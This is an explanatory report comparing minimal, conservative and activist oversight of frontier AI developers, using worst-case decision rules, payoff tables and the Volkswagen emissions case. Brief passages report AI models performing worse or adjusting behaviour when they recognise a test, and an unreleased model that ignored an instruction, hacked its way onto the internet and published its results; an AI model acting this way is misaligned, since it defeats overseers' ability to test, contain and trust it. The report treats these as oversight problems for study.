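# Regulating frontier AI developers who may act in bad faith: minimal, conservative and activist oversight compared

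## What are minimal, conservative and activist oversight, and why does the firms' good faith matter?

Frontier AI regulation is the law and official practice governing the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These frontier developers, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train a model on vast amounts of text, images and code, test it, use it internally and then sell access to it. Building a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the research, and at the recent rate of growth the largest training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Independent scientists cannot afford to repeat a developer's work to check it.

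The possibility of severe harm to the public sets these models apart from other software. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) centers its definition of a frontier model on this possibility. Its examples include a model that lets a non-expert design and make a biological or chemical weapon, and a model that evades human control by deceiving people.

Most of the people such a model could hurt have no dealings with its developer. Economists call harm to people outside a transaction an externality, and the parties to the transaction have little reason to prevent it. People whose faces appear in fake intimate images already suffer this kind of harm. Competition makes the problem worse, because a firm that holds a model back for another month of testing pays for the delay and may lose customers to a less careful rival, while much of the benefit goes to strangers.

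Developers also know more about their models and conduct than regulators or the public do, a gap called information asymmetry. A developer knows which data it used, what safety problems arose during development and how the model scored on internal tests, but it publishes only part of this. Firms can have good reasons for secrecy, such as protecting trade secrets or keeping a model secure, but secrecy can also hide bad practice, and outsiders have trouble telling the difference.

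The information gap is widest for models that a company uses but has not released. Users complain about released models and researchers probe them, but Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that internal models leave no such traces, and regulators mostly learn what the company chooses to tell them. They contrast this with nuclear power, where American government inspectors work on site with live access to monitoring data, and with medicines, where companies must send the regulator their trial plans and results before and during testing. They describe AI oversight as circular, because it requires information that companies could only be compelled to provide under oversight. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), developers would keep some of their advantage even under a legal duty to share information, because experienced staff have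 tacit knowledge that they cannot easily write down.

Ignorance is a separate problem. Nobody, including the developer, can reliably explain why a model produces a particular output, and in experiments some models have performed worse when tested than they do elsewhere. Regulators who can demand documents still cannot get knowledge that the firm does not have.

### Three regimes and four features

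Systems of oversight differ in when the regulator acts, who has to prove what, how much discretion officials have and what information they can demand. Discretion means freedom to decide a case on its merits instead of applying a rule that already settles it. An official who may refuse a licence to any model she considers unsafe has far more discretion than one who must refuse every model that scores above a published limit on a test.

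Minimal oversight relies on general law, liability after harm and duties to disclose. Firms set their own safety standards and need nobody's permission. Under conservative oversight, the law sets a few fixed limits and duties in advance, outsiders check that firms comply, and the regulator has little to decide. Activist oversight gives a regulator broad powers to demand information and to license, delay, alter or stop development and deployment.

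| | Minimal | Conservative | Activist |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the regulator acts | After harm, or after a missing or false disclosure | Before harm, when a firm reaches a limit | At any stage, before or after release |
| Who must prove what | Victims or the state prove that the firm broke the law | The firm shows an outside checker that it is within the limits | The firm satisfies officials that the model is safe enough |
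| Officials' discretion | Little: courts apply general law | Little: the rule settles most cases | Wide |
| Information they can demand | Disclosures that the law requires, and records that a court orders the firm to hand over | Whatever the checker needs to test the limits | Internal records, test results, access to models and staff |

No standard typology uses these three names together, and the nearest equivalents divide the field differently. Schiff (2026), in *Future Trends in Global AI Governance*, contrasts "robust" with "minimalistic" monitoring and enforcement. Larouche and Yu (2025), in *Between Permission and Protection*, distinguish laws by burden of proof. "Protective" law requires evidence that an invention benefits society before it can spread, as with medicines, while "permissive" law lets it spread without prior examination. Anderljung and colleagues, several of whom worked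 for AI companies, set out increasingly strict options, from self-regulation and voluntary certification, through binding standards under an authority that can investigate and fine, to a licence requirement for deploying or even developing a model. Conservative oversight, which uses the binding standards but leaves the authority little choice about how to apply them, is not a separate option in that series.

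Here, a "conservative" regulator enforces a handful of fixed rules and otherwise lets firms do as they like. Other writers use the word for nearly the opposite. Montazerhodjat and Lo, in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, call the American drug regulator conservative where it demands very strict proof. For an untreatable illness such as pancreatic cancer, the usual standard tolerates a 2.5 per cent chance of approving a drug that does not work. Their analysis weighs that mistake against the harm to patients of withholding a drug that does work, and would tolerate 27.9 per cent. In AI policy, an approach that restrains whatever might do harm is usually called precautionary, and *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022) objects that it treats innovation as "guilty until proven innocent". In this report, an agency that forbids every model its officials do not yet believe to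 be safe is activist, even if it acts out of caution.

Any of these regimes can stop an innovation that should have gone ahead or let through one that should have been stopped. Kaivanto (2025) describes these errors as mistaken red lights and mistaken green lights. Requiring stricter proof generally reduces mistaken green lights but increases mistaken red ones.

The three regimes are points on a scale, and real laws mix them. A country might leave most harms to the courts, set a hard limit on help with biological weapons and give an agency emergency powers over everything else. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes Britain as less cautious than the European Union and readier to address risks than the United States. Britain's existing regulators lightly regulate the use of AI, and a government institute monitors the most serious risks, but as of 2025 no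 British law regulated frontier development itself. Some mixtures include private overseers. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes specialised private bodies that would define and enforce rules for the firms, arguing that they would lag less far behind the firms' knowledge than an ordinary agency does.

There is an economic case for combining lawsuits after harm with safety rules before it. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, named four factors that decide between them: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the damage, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run. In a companion model, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), safety rules are imperfect because the regulator knows too little about the risk, and liability leads firms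 to take too little care because they may escape suit or be unable to pay. Either can work better than the other, and using both is generally an improvement. All of these problems plausibly apply to frontier AI. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer for legislators, also expect an effective regime to need both. Preventive rules suit irreversible harms, but lawmakers have to predict those harms and may forbid too much. Remedies after the event let society learn from experience, but people are hurt while it learns.

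### One test result under each regime

Suppose a developer plans to release a model in six weeks. Its safety team finds in an internal test that the model can guide an untrained person through most of the steps of making a dangerous virus. A rival is about to launch a similar product, and the managers would rather go ahead with the release.

Under minimal oversight, the company does not have to tell outsiders about the result before the release. The law may require it to publish a safety policy and a summary of its testing, but the company writes the summary. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes reports on the capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance of models that companies run internally. Disclosure would then come earlier, but the company would still write the reports. A duty to report incidents might not cover the case, since nothing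 has happened yet. That would depend largely on how the law defines an incident, as it does for the European duty that LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* examines.

So the result will probably stay inside the company unless an employee leaks it, or unless someone makes the virus, people fall ill and their lawyers obtain the company's records. A court could then award damages, and the concealed result would be powerful evidence. The prospect of such a lawsuit gives managers a reason to prevent harm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) goes further and argues that when a firm can do great harm to others and knows far more about the risk than they do, disclosure cannot restore the firm's incentive to prevent that harm, so liability must. But damages are a poor remedy for an epidemic, and they may exceed everything the company owns.

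Now suppose the law bans the release of any model that scores above a set level on a specified test of help with biological weapons, and requires that an outside laboratory the developer did not choose run the test. The firm's private finding then matters much less. The laboratory tests the model before release and gets a similar score, so the firm cannot release the model until it has changed it and passed. Nobody weighs the commercial benefits, so the managers have nobody to persuade. But the laboratory catches the danger only because the legislators had thought of biological weapons. If the safety team had found an alarming ability that the law did not cover, the firm could have released the model on schedule without breaking any rule. A limit set in the wrong place would also block a harmless model just as automatically.

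Under activist oversight, a developer applies for a licence, and officials can ask for all its test results, question the safety team, order further tests, delay the release or restrict it to selected customers. They are not limited to a list of dangers, so they can act on a finding in the file even if no legislator foresaw the risk. But the file may omit the finding. Carpenter and Ting's *Regulatory Error with Endogenous Agendas* models a roughly similar approval process, in which an uninformed regulator may veto a better-informed firm's submission. However, the model assumes that the firm's experiments are publicly observable. Because a developer's internal tests are private, officials who do not know what to ask for may see no problem in the application and approve it. Managers can also try to influence how officials use their discretion. They can argue that the test was artificial, that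 the safeguards will hold and that a rival will release anyway, and an official with less expertise than the applicant may find this hard to answer.

The three regimes lead to different outcomes here because these managers want to release the model. With an honest and careful developer, the outcomes would have been much the same, because the managers would have read the result, postponed the release and repaired the model whether or not anyone could make them.

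### From honest error to deception

A firm can fail the public without acting in bad faith. The safety team might have designed the test badly, missed the danger and sincerely reported that the model was safe. The remedy for such an honest error is better science or a second opinion. Anderljung and colleagues allow for this possibility when they write of developers releasing a dangerous model "knowingly or not". Whether the error was honest makes no difference to the people who catch the virus, but it matters a great deal for the design of oversight, because a sincerely mistaken firm will usually welcome a correction, or at least not obstruct it.

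Ordinary self-interest is not bad faith either. A self-interested firm reports the result truthfully to the regulator but still releases the model, because the law permits it and most of the risk falls on other people. The only problem is this externality, and a credible threat of damages or a binding limit could change the managers' calculation.

Bad faith begins with compliance in form only. Suppose the law requires a test for dangerous biological knowledge. A firm could run one for an afternoon, using questions unlikely to draw the knowledge out, and truthfully report that the model passed. Curl and Rozenshtein observe that a regulator can easily verify whether a firm has submitted a model for review, but will find it much harder to establish whether the firm's internal safety practice matches its public commitments. A rule that requires only the submission is therefore very easy to satisfy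 without serious safety work.

A firm that sets out to deceive goes further. It deletes the result, tells officials that no such test took place, or sends the laboratory a tamer version of the model than the one it means to sell. The regulator can then no longer rely on management for truthful answers, and outsiders have to depend on employees who speak up, records that are hard to forge, and their own tests. In the deterrence research that Curl and Rozenshtein cite, the certainty of punishment matters far more than its severity, and a firm that expects nobody to find the deleted test has little to fear from even an enormous fine.

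These categories are hard to tell apart in practice. A manager who tells the team to repeat the test "under realistic conditions" may be correcting a mistake or trying to get a better score, and the paperwork looks the same either way. The regulator therefore has to choose its methods without knowing the manager's motive.

That uncertainty matters for one of the more appealing proposals for regulating frontier AI. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) argues that because regulators have limited expertise, developers should be responsible for working out adequate safety practices, and officials should draw on their knowledge through a collaborative relationship. It also accepts that developers' incentives are misaligned with the public's and that developers need close oversight. The arrangement makes good sense when firms act in good faith, because the people who know most make the decisions,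 and honest engineers may volunteer less information to a regulator who treats them as suspects. But if a firm acts in bad faith, the arrangement lets the party that gains most from a weak safety standard set that standard, and the regulator lacks the expertise to notice.

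## How can an institution be tested against its worst case?

A regulator who lets developers write their own safety standards relies on their good faith. The developers may well act in good faith, but a legislator deciding whether to allow this also needs to know how much the public would lose if they did not. To find out, philosophers and economists assume that the people in an institution are more selfish or more ignorant than anyone expects, and then work out what the institution would produce.

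### Supposing every man a knave

In *Of the Independency of Parliament* (1741), the Scottish philosopher David Hume endorsed a maxim from earlier political writers that anyone who designs a government should suppose every man to be a knave who acts only from private interest. Alexander Hamilton, one of the framers of the American constitution, later borrowed the maxim from Hume.

Hume thought it strange that the maxim "every man is a knave" should be true in politics when it is false in fact. He explained that people behave worse in groups. Honour is a strong check on a person acting alone, because he loses the respect of those around him if he cheats. If he cheats for his party, his colleagues approve, and he soon learns to ignore everyone else's complaints. An assembly also decides by majority, so once self-interest moves most of the members, the whole body acts as if none of them cared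 about the public.

The same reasoning applies to the staff of a company or an agency. An engineer who would never lie to a neighbour may still sign a misleading test summary if her colleagues consider it loyal. Farrant and Paganelli (2005), in *Are Two Knaves Better Than One?*, explain in modern terms that when one member of a large group cheats, the whole group shares the damage to its reputation, so the cheat bears only a small part of it.

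Hume proposed looking at the separate interest of each body of government and asking whether the division of power makes that interest coincide with the public's. He thought the House of Commons was powerful enough to take over the whole British constitution. It held back because the Crown had jobs and honours to hand out, and most members stood to lose if the House gained power. Hume was willing to call this influence corruption, but he thought some of it was necessary.

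### Why assume that people are worse than they are?

The economists Brennan and Buchanan (1985) revived the maxim in *Modeling the Individual for Constitutional Analysis*, explaining it with the example of a building contract. A homeowner checks a builder's reputation and would not hire anyone she thought dishonest. She still has a lawyer draft the contract as though the builder would cheat her at every opportunity, because that is when she would need a contract.

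They also insisted that a fair comparison make the same assumptions about motive on both sides. If an analyst compares a market of selfish traders with an agency of devoted officials, any difference in the results may come entirely from the people rather than the rules.

Another of their arguments is that working out the harm of monopoly from the average price gives too low a figure. They assume that harm grows with the square of the distance from the competitive outcome. Suppose that half of all monopolists charge the full monopoly price and the other half, out of public spirit, charge the competitive price. If those charging the full price do 100 units of harm each and the others do none, the average harm is 50. A monopolist charging the average price, halfway between the two, would do only 25. To get 50 from a single imaginary monopolist, an economist has to place it about 71 per cent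 of the way towards the worst behaviour.

Something similar holds for AI developers if harm rises faster than the corner-cutting that causes it. This seems plausible, because a firm that skips all its safety tests probably does more than twice the harm of one that skips half. Even a few tests will catch the most obvious dangers.

Still, 71 per cent is less than 100, so the argument justifies a model of behaviour somewhat worse than the average but gives no reason to look at the worst case alone. Anyone who knew the mix of good and bad firms could average the harm directly, without the pessimistic assumption. *Modeling the Individual for Constitutional Choice*, an article on the same research programme, goes further and argues that every existing defence of the self-interest assumption fails, including the arguments from symmetry and from increasing costs.

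Pessimistic rules also have drawbacks, as Brennan and Buchanan acknowledge. A constitutional ban on budget deficits would restrain a reckless government, but it might also stop a wise one from steadying the economy. Farrant and Paganelli quote Buchanan's story of asking a fellow economist, Richard Musgrave, whether he would muzzle a pet tiger in case it bit somebody. Musgrave said no, because he might want the tiger to eat the grass.

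### Robust institutions

Levy (2002), in *Robust Institutions*, connected this way of thinking with statistics, where a method is robust if it still works tolerably well when its assumptions fail. For example, the measurements 9, 10, 10, 10 and 11 have a mean of 10 and a median (the middle value) of 10. If a clerk types 1100 instead of 11, the mean jumps to about 228 while the median stays at 10. The mean can be the more precise summary when errors are well behaved, but a single bad entry can distort it badly.

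Every designed institution rests on a theory of how the people in it will behave. Levy calls an institution robust if there is a limit to how much worse it performs when that theory is false. His example of a fragile institution is central planning. Its defenders assumed that planners would set prices in the public interest, and on that assumption a planned economy could look more efficient than a market. In practice, according to Levy, the planners used their position to enrich themselves, and nothing in the design limited the damage.

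Levy's definition measures how much an institution's results worsen in the worst case, but not how good they are. A total ban on frontier models would therefore pass the test easily if it did the same harm whoever was in charge.

The economists Peter Boettke, Peter Leeson and J. Robert Subrick then added ignorance to selfishness, and the combined programme became known as robust political economy. In *Back to the BOG, Austrian-style*, Subrick (2006) says the programme starts by assuming that planners are self-interested and lack perfect information. Subrick discusses an argument by Crampton and Farrant that a selfish planner who cannot do the economic calculations is less able to exploit the public, so ignorance makes the ordinary citizen better off. Subrick thinks they overstate their results. But an official who wants to favour one AI company needs to know how to do it effectively, so a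 regulator that is both corrupt and ignorant might do less harm than one that is only corrupt.

*Robust Political Economy* (Pennington, 2011) applied the programme much more widely, to defend a minimal state and open markets against their main critics. Pennington tests every institution against two problems. The knowledge problem is that people decide with poor information and make mistakes, so a good institution helps them learn and keeps the consequences of each mistake small. The incentive problem is that people may act opportunistically, so a good institution gives even selfish people a reason to benefit others. *Robust Political Economy and the Priority of Markets* (Pennington, 2017) added that more research will not cure all ignorance, because people often do not know what they do not know. A legislature that lists dangerous AI abilities faces the same problem.

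Pennington's answer to both problems is competition. If many people decide separately, each error does limited damage and others can copy whatever works. Suppliers also have a reason not to cheat customers who can leave.

Both parts of this answer are weaker for frontier AI. The right to leave protects a developer's customers, but not other people who fall ill from a virus made with its model's help. Trial and error works well when errors are small, but a single firm's error could be very large. Pennington says that an institution has to deal with harm to third parties, so one can accept his test and still doubt that minimal oversight passes it. Cowen (2018) raises that doubt from within the programme in *Robust Against Whom?*. He suggests that, depending on what counts as a worst case, a minimal state may be less robust than some social democratic or conservative alternatives ("conservative"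 in the ordinary political sense).

### Comparing institutions and guaranteeing a result

Pennington's method only compares institutions with one another. Anyone who favours one of them has to explain how and why it would suffer less from ignorance and selfishness than the others. This explanation does not require numbers. The method can identify the least bad of three regimes, but that regime may still be terrible.

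A guarantee is a more ambitious claim. It says that the result will be no worse than a certain figure, whatever happens within a stated list of possibilities. Whoever offers one needs a complete list of what might happen and a correct figure for each entry, because the guarantee cannot be relied on if either is wrong.

Comparing institutions also fails to settle the choice when none is best in every situation. If activist oversight is better with dishonest firms and minimal oversight is better with an incompetent agency, a legislature has to weigh one situation against the other. The usual way is to multiply each payoff by its probability and add up the results. But nobody has good probabilities for how often AI companies will deceive a regulator that does not exist yet. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who distinguished it from ordinary risk. Two decision rules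 don't require probabilities.

Maximin chooses the option whose worst possible payoff is highest. If u(r, s) is the payoff of regime r in situation s, the rule selects the regime with the highest minimum of u(r, s) over all situations. Statisticians usually speak of minimising the maximum loss, which is the same rule if loss is the payoff with its sign reversed. The opposite rule, maximax, chooses the option with the highest possible payoff, however bad its other possible outcomes are.

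Minimax regret selects the regime whose largest regret across all situations is smallest. A regime's regret in a situation is the difference between its payoff and the best payoff available there, so a regime that yields 50 where another would have yielded 90 has a regret of 40. This rule protects against choosing a regime that does much worse than an available alternative, whereas maximin protects against a terrible result.

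There is no consensus on when to use worst-case rules. *Robustness and Macroeconomic Policy* (Barlevy, 2010) reports that several economists recommend minimising the worst-case loss when policymakers cannot assign precise probabilities, and reviews their critics' objections. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Maximin* (2020) that the maximin rule is generally a bad idea for regulators because it is likely to reduce well-being, though he allows for exceptions. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024), he suggested that readers might take his concluding paragraphs as a "(mildly desperate) request for help" from decision theorists.

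### A worked example

The payoffs below are invented. Zero means society is no better or worse off than if nobody had built frontier models. A failing regulator may be ignorant, self-interested or captured (it has come to serve the firms it regulates).

| | A: honest firms, able regulator | B: bad-faith firms, able regulator | C: honest firms, failing regulator | D: bad-faith firms, failing regulator |
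|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 90 | −40 | 90 | −40 |
| Conservative | 50 | 10 | 30 | −10 |
| Activist | 80 | 60 | −20 | −50 |

Minimal oversight works very well with honest firms, which release useful models without delay, and badly with dishonest ones. The regulator has so little to do that its quality makes no difference. Conservative oversight never does great harm, but it loses some of the benefit even in good conditions because its fixed limits block some harmless models. Activist oversight works extremely well if the officials are able, even when firms are dishonest, but if the officials fail, they hold back good models and approve bad ones.

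Two people can both claim to be preparing for the worst and still choose different kinds of oversight. Someone who worries only about firms will look at columns A and B, where the worst payoffs are −40 for minimal, 10 for conservative and 60 for activist oversight, so the maximin choice is activist. Someone who trusts the firms and worries only about the government will look at columns A and C, where the worst payoffs are 90, 30 and −20 in the same order, and will choose minimal.

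Across all four columns, the worst payoff is −40 for minimal oversight, −10 for conservative oversight and −50 for activist oversight, so the maximin choice is conservative. Suspecting more people therefore does not necessarily lead to the most forceful regime. Barlevy similarly argues that in economic policy, concern about worst cases does not always call for a more aggressive response to news.

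To find the regrets, subtract each payoff from the best one in its column. The best payoffs are 90, 60, 90 and −10.

| Regret | A | B | C | D | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 0 | 100 | 0 | 30 | 100 |
| Conservative | 40 | 50 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Activist | 10 | 0 | 110 | 40 | 110 |

Conservative oversight is also the best choice under minimax regret, with a largest regret of 60. It does best on Levy's measure too, because its worst result is 60 points below its result in column A, compared with 130 for each of the others.

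A simple average favours minimal oversight instead. If all four situations are equally likely, minimal oversight averages 25, conservative 20 and activist 17.5. Maximax also favours minimal oversight, because its best outcome, 90, is the highest of the three. On these figures, a legislature that is content with a good average result and can bear the loss when things go wrong has no reason to choose the conservative regime.

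### How easily the rankings change

Small changes to the table can overturn all of these results. The case for activist oversight in columns A and B depends on able officials catching dishonest firms. If firms can hide the crucial test result even from able officials, its payoff might fall from 60 to 5, and conservative oversight would become the maximin choice for those columns, with a worst-case payoff of 10. The case for minimal oversight in columns A and C depends on honest firms being competent. If honest mistakes reduce its payoff from 90 to 25, conservative oversight becomes the maximin choice there too, with a worst-case payoff of 30.

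The choice of conservative oversight across all four columns depends heavily on the −10 in column D, which rests on the assumption that a limit will still restrain a dishonest firm after the regulator has failed. *Robust Institutions* (Farrant 2004), a reply to Levy with the same main title, objects to this kind of step. Brennan and Buchanan had compared constitutional limits to railings and fences, which work no matter who is standing next to them. But a legal limit works only if somebody enforces it, and anyone who assumes that everyone is selfish cannot also assume an honest enforcer. Farrant concludes that such worst-case thinking hides a best-case assumption.

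Suppose a captured agency lets firms send their models to a friendly laboratory, and the −10 becomes −45. The maximin choice is now minimal oversight, whose worst payoff is −40, although the minimax regret choice is still conservative oversight. But the minimal row has the same weakness, because its payoffs in columns C and D match those in A and B only if the courts remain honest and competent while the regulator does not.

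Farrant and Paganelli think that Hume had an answer to this problem. In his account, each selfish party keeps the others in check, so he did not need an honest enforcer. A law on frontier AI could try to copy this by giving several parties, such as rival developers, insurers and independent laboratories, something to gain from exposing a breach. But the constitution that Hume admired had no author and grew out of centuries of conflict and bargaining, so it offers little guidance to a legislature that has to draft a statute this year.

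Activist oversight would have the best worst case of the three if courts could quickly overturn a failing agency's decisions, so that activist oversight's payoffs in columns C and D were never worse than −5.

Minimax regret can reverse the ranking of two options when a third is removed. Suppose parliament rules out activist oversight before the debate begins. The best available payoff in column B then falls from 60 to 10, and the largest regret of minimal oversight falls from 100 to 50. The largest regret of conservative oversight is still 60, so minimal oversight now ranks above it, although neither regime has changed. Many decision theorists count this against the rule. Maximin does not have this defect, but it ignores everything except the worst payoff. Under maximin, a regime with payoffs of 1,000 in three columns and −11 in the fourth would rank below conservative oversight.

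The average depends on both the payoffs and the probabilities. If bad faith under minimal oversight leads to a loss of 60 instead of 40, its average drops to 15 and conservative oversight leads. Even a loss of 60 may be far too small if an epidemic is possible. The ranking can also change under the original payoffs. If the regulator fails half the time, whatever the firms do, and firms act in bad faith 60 per cent of the time, the averages are 12 for minimal, 16 for conservative and 15 for activist oversight. If firms act in bad faith 80 per cent of the time, they are −14, 8 and 10. So each of the three regimes can have the highest average, depending on how common bad faith is.

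### Inventing worst cases

Anyone who dislikes the result of a maximin analysis can add another scenario to the payoff table. Suppose there is an epidemic, and a fixed limit has blocked the model that would have found a treatment. If the payoffs are 40 for minimal oversight, −100 for conservative and 20 for activist, the maximin choice changes from conservative to minimal. An opponent can then add a scenario in which an untested model helps somebody start the epidemic. If the payoffs there are −500, 10 and 20, the choice changes to activist. This can go on indefinitely, because it is always possible to describe a worse case for any institution.

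Every regime should be tested against the same list of situations, each with a believable account of how it would arise. In *Why Political Philosophy Should Be Robust*, Kirshner and Spinner-Halev (2023) similarly argue that political theories should withstand reasonable changes in their assumptions. One condition under which Sunstein finds maximin attractive is that the worst cases are very bad and not improbable, and ordinary cost-benefit analysis might then recommend avoiding them anyway. Robust political economy also limits the cases to consider, since it mostly tests institutions against ordinary ignorance and selfishness and does not need to assume exceptionally evil people.

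For frontier AI, though, people will disagree about which disasters are believable. Counting only disasters with a precedent would exclude some of the harms that led people to propose regulation. If disasters without a precedent also count, the result depends heavily on who writes the list. An analyst can at least show which scenario decides the result, so that readers can judge whether to take that scenario seriously.

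### Pessimism about one side only

Cowen reports that many critics accuse robust political economy of a hidden bias toward free markets. Its main proponents do tend to describe the failures of government at length and then recommend less of it. Pennington makes the reverse complaint about the economist Joseph Stiglitz. He argues that Stiglitz carefully lists the imperfections of markets but never explains why regulators would be better informed or better motivated.

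Both complaints could be right, and they have the same remedy. Pennington (2016), in *Robust Political Economy Revisited*, says that anyone who proposes an institution should ask whether it is as prone to ignorance and bad incentives as the problem it is meant to solve. In the worked example, this means using all four columns, because looking only at A and B leaves out the failures of government, and looking only at A and C leaves out the failures of firms.

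Firms and regulators may not be equally dangerous, even if we assume that the people in them have the same motives. Brennan and Buchanan ask for the same assumptions about people but expect different rules to produce different behaviour. An official and a company manager may be equally selfish, but the manager may gain a fortune from an early release, while the official is more likely to fear the blame for an accident. As a result, the manager could release too much and the official could permit too little.

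### Do rules for knaves make people worse?

The law may itself affect whether firms are honest, although the columns have so far been independent of the rows. The economists Bruno Frey and Samuel Bowles and the social policy scholar Julian Le Grand have each argued that people who behave well because they think it right may lose that motive when the rules treat them as cheats or put a price on good behaviour. Economists call this crowding out.

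In an experiment, Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini had a group of Israeli day-care centres fine parents who collected their children late. More parents came late, apparently because they now saw lateness as something they could pay for, and they kept coming late after the centres dropped the fine. Similarly, a safety researcher at an AI company who used to look for any danger she could think of might run only the required tests once the law prescribes a list.

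Crowding out does not affect the maximin choice unless it changes the payoffs, because that choice already rests on the worst assumptions about everyone, but it can greatly change the average payoff. If the regulator fails half the time and firms act in bad faith 40 per cent of the time, conservative oversight averages 24. If the rules themselves push bad faith up to 70 per cent, the average falls to 12. A legislature that designs only for the worst case would overlook this loss, even though it might recur every year.

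Brennan and Buchanan reply that good motives are "delicate flowers" that may need protection from the selfish. In one of their examples, a mildly altruistic person will cooperate only if she expects about 90 per cent of the people she deals with to do the same. Otherwise she acts selfishly, just to protect herself. The example fits competition between AI developers rather well, since a careful firm that keeps losing customers to careless rivals may eventually stop being careful. A limit that binds all developers reduces the business a firm loses by being careful.

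It is also unclear how far the evidence on crowding out applies to companies. A small fine can change how a parent thinks about being late, but a company's board with billions of dollars at stake was probably already focused on the money, and Hume would have expected its members to encourage one another. Crowding out is more likely among employees, whose willingness to speak frankly is one of the few ways outsiders can learn what a test really found.

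Le Grand, who called well-motivated people knights, looked for rules that would work for both knights and knaves. A limit on how dangerous a model's test results can be before release comes fairly close, because a developer that would have held the model back anyway loses little and has no reason to feel accused. Officials who can question any employee about any file are more likely to cause offence, and may end up with more documents but fewer candid conversations.

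## What can developers hide, and what does their record show?

Officials regulating frontier AI have few ways to learn what a developer knows unless its employees are frank. At least five kinds of fact that matter to a regulator normally stay inside the developer.

| What the developer knows | How it could hide this | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Which internal models exist | Say nothing, or present a new model as a version of an old one | Employees, records of computing use, a duty to register models |
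| What the models can do | Test them half-heartedly, or give outside testers a weaker version | Tests by outsiders on the model that staff actually use |
| How staff use them | Describe everyday work as research, or report it only in summary | Usage logs, inspections, accidents |
| Which tests it ran and dropped | Publish only the reassuring results | A register of tests made before they start, computing logs |
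| How close a rival is | Exaggerate the rival's progress | Confidential reports from several firms, compared with one another |

A developer can hide a model by not announcing it, although training a large one leaves some traces. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) looked in *Signals in the Noise* for signs by which outsiders could detect an AI system that had escaped human control, and some of the same signs might help a regulator find a hidden model. Anyone can read procurement records and regulatory filings, but a purchase of chips does not show what the buyer trained on them. Many of the most informative traces, such as a developer's internal logs, are private.

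A falsely low test score may come from a dishonest firm, a careless one or an honest one whose model recognised the test and adjusted its behaviour. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) reports that recent models do this.

A developer can hide danger without falsifying any results by leaving out unfavourable test runs. Suppose that a dangerous model has a 20 per cent chance of looking safe on any one run of a test, because results vary with the questions. A firm that runs the test once has an 80 per cent chance of seeing the danger. If it runs the test ten times, and the runs are independent, it has an 89 per cent chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of getting at least one reassuring score to publish. Every number in its report would be true, so outsiders could discover the omission only by finding out about the other runs.

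Developers now make some of their safety promises depend on how close their rivals are. According to reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly grading of AI companies by a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, leading developers do not require strict application of their own policies when competitors have nothing similar. A firm that wants to relax a safeguard can point to a competitor's unreleased model, which the regulator cannot see and the firm may only be guessing about. An agency that received confidential reports from every developer would know more about their relative progress than any of them, which is one of the few subjects on which a regulator could be better informed.

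### Why internal models are the hardest case

Internal models leave so few traces that officials may never use even a strong power to demand information. Kwon and Casper give the example of a bill introduced in the US Senate in 2025, which would let officials request a developer's code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but officials would have to know which company to ask. A firm that kept its model in-house could ignore the law for years, unless an employee spoke up or the firm released the model.

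Officials may also have no obvious moment to ask about an internal model because, unlike a product with a release date, it may come into use gradually. Staff may train it further on the company's own code, connect it to other systems and make copies for different jobs. If each change looks minor, the model that officials heard about in January may be much more capable by March without the company having made any change it considers worth reporting.

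Internal versions of a model can be more dangerous than public ones. Researchers often work with "helpful-only" models, which lack the training to refuse harmful requests, and some internal systems can edit company code or start training runs. These systems also help build their successors. Anthropic said in June 2026 that its model Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the company's internal code, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*.

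The same article describes a case in which outsiders knew about a model but not about its behaviour. In May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model made headlines for its mathematics. It had also ignored an instruction to keep its test results private, hacked its way onto the internet and posted the results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. OpenAI disclosed this in July, at least ten weeks after it happened. Until then, an official who had read the praise for the model's mathematics would have had no particular reason to ask how it had behaved during testing.

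American law would not necessarily have made the incident public sooner. CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* reported in September 2026 that no general American rule requires developers to disclose dangerous behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. The federal government invites companies to submit models before release, but its testing framework is confidential and companies do not have to say whether they took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

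The public often depends on staff to learn what developers hide. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* recounts a November 2026 report by the news site Axios, which drew on more than two dozen people, that unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic were far more capable than public ones and hard to control. Such sources are anonymous and may be wrong, and companies can discourage them. Only two of the nine companies in the safety index, Anthropic and OpenAI, had published a whistleblowing policy. Reviewers criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a former insider.

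### What proven deception looks like: Volkswagen

The German carmaker Volkswagen deceived a regulator for more than five years. From the 2009 model year, it sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised the official emissions test, partly from the movement of the steering wheel, and ran the pollution controls fully only during the test. The US Environmental Protection Agency announced in September 2015 that about 482,000 American cars contained the software and emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen soon said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. In 2017 it pleaded guilty to criminal charges and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in American criminal and civil penalties.

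Volkswagen had written its diesel cars' software to pass the official laboratory test, so the test could not detect their excess emissions. Engineers at West Virginia University discovered the problem by driving three diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, had paid for the work in the hope of showing that American diesels were clean. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit and another 5 to 20 times.

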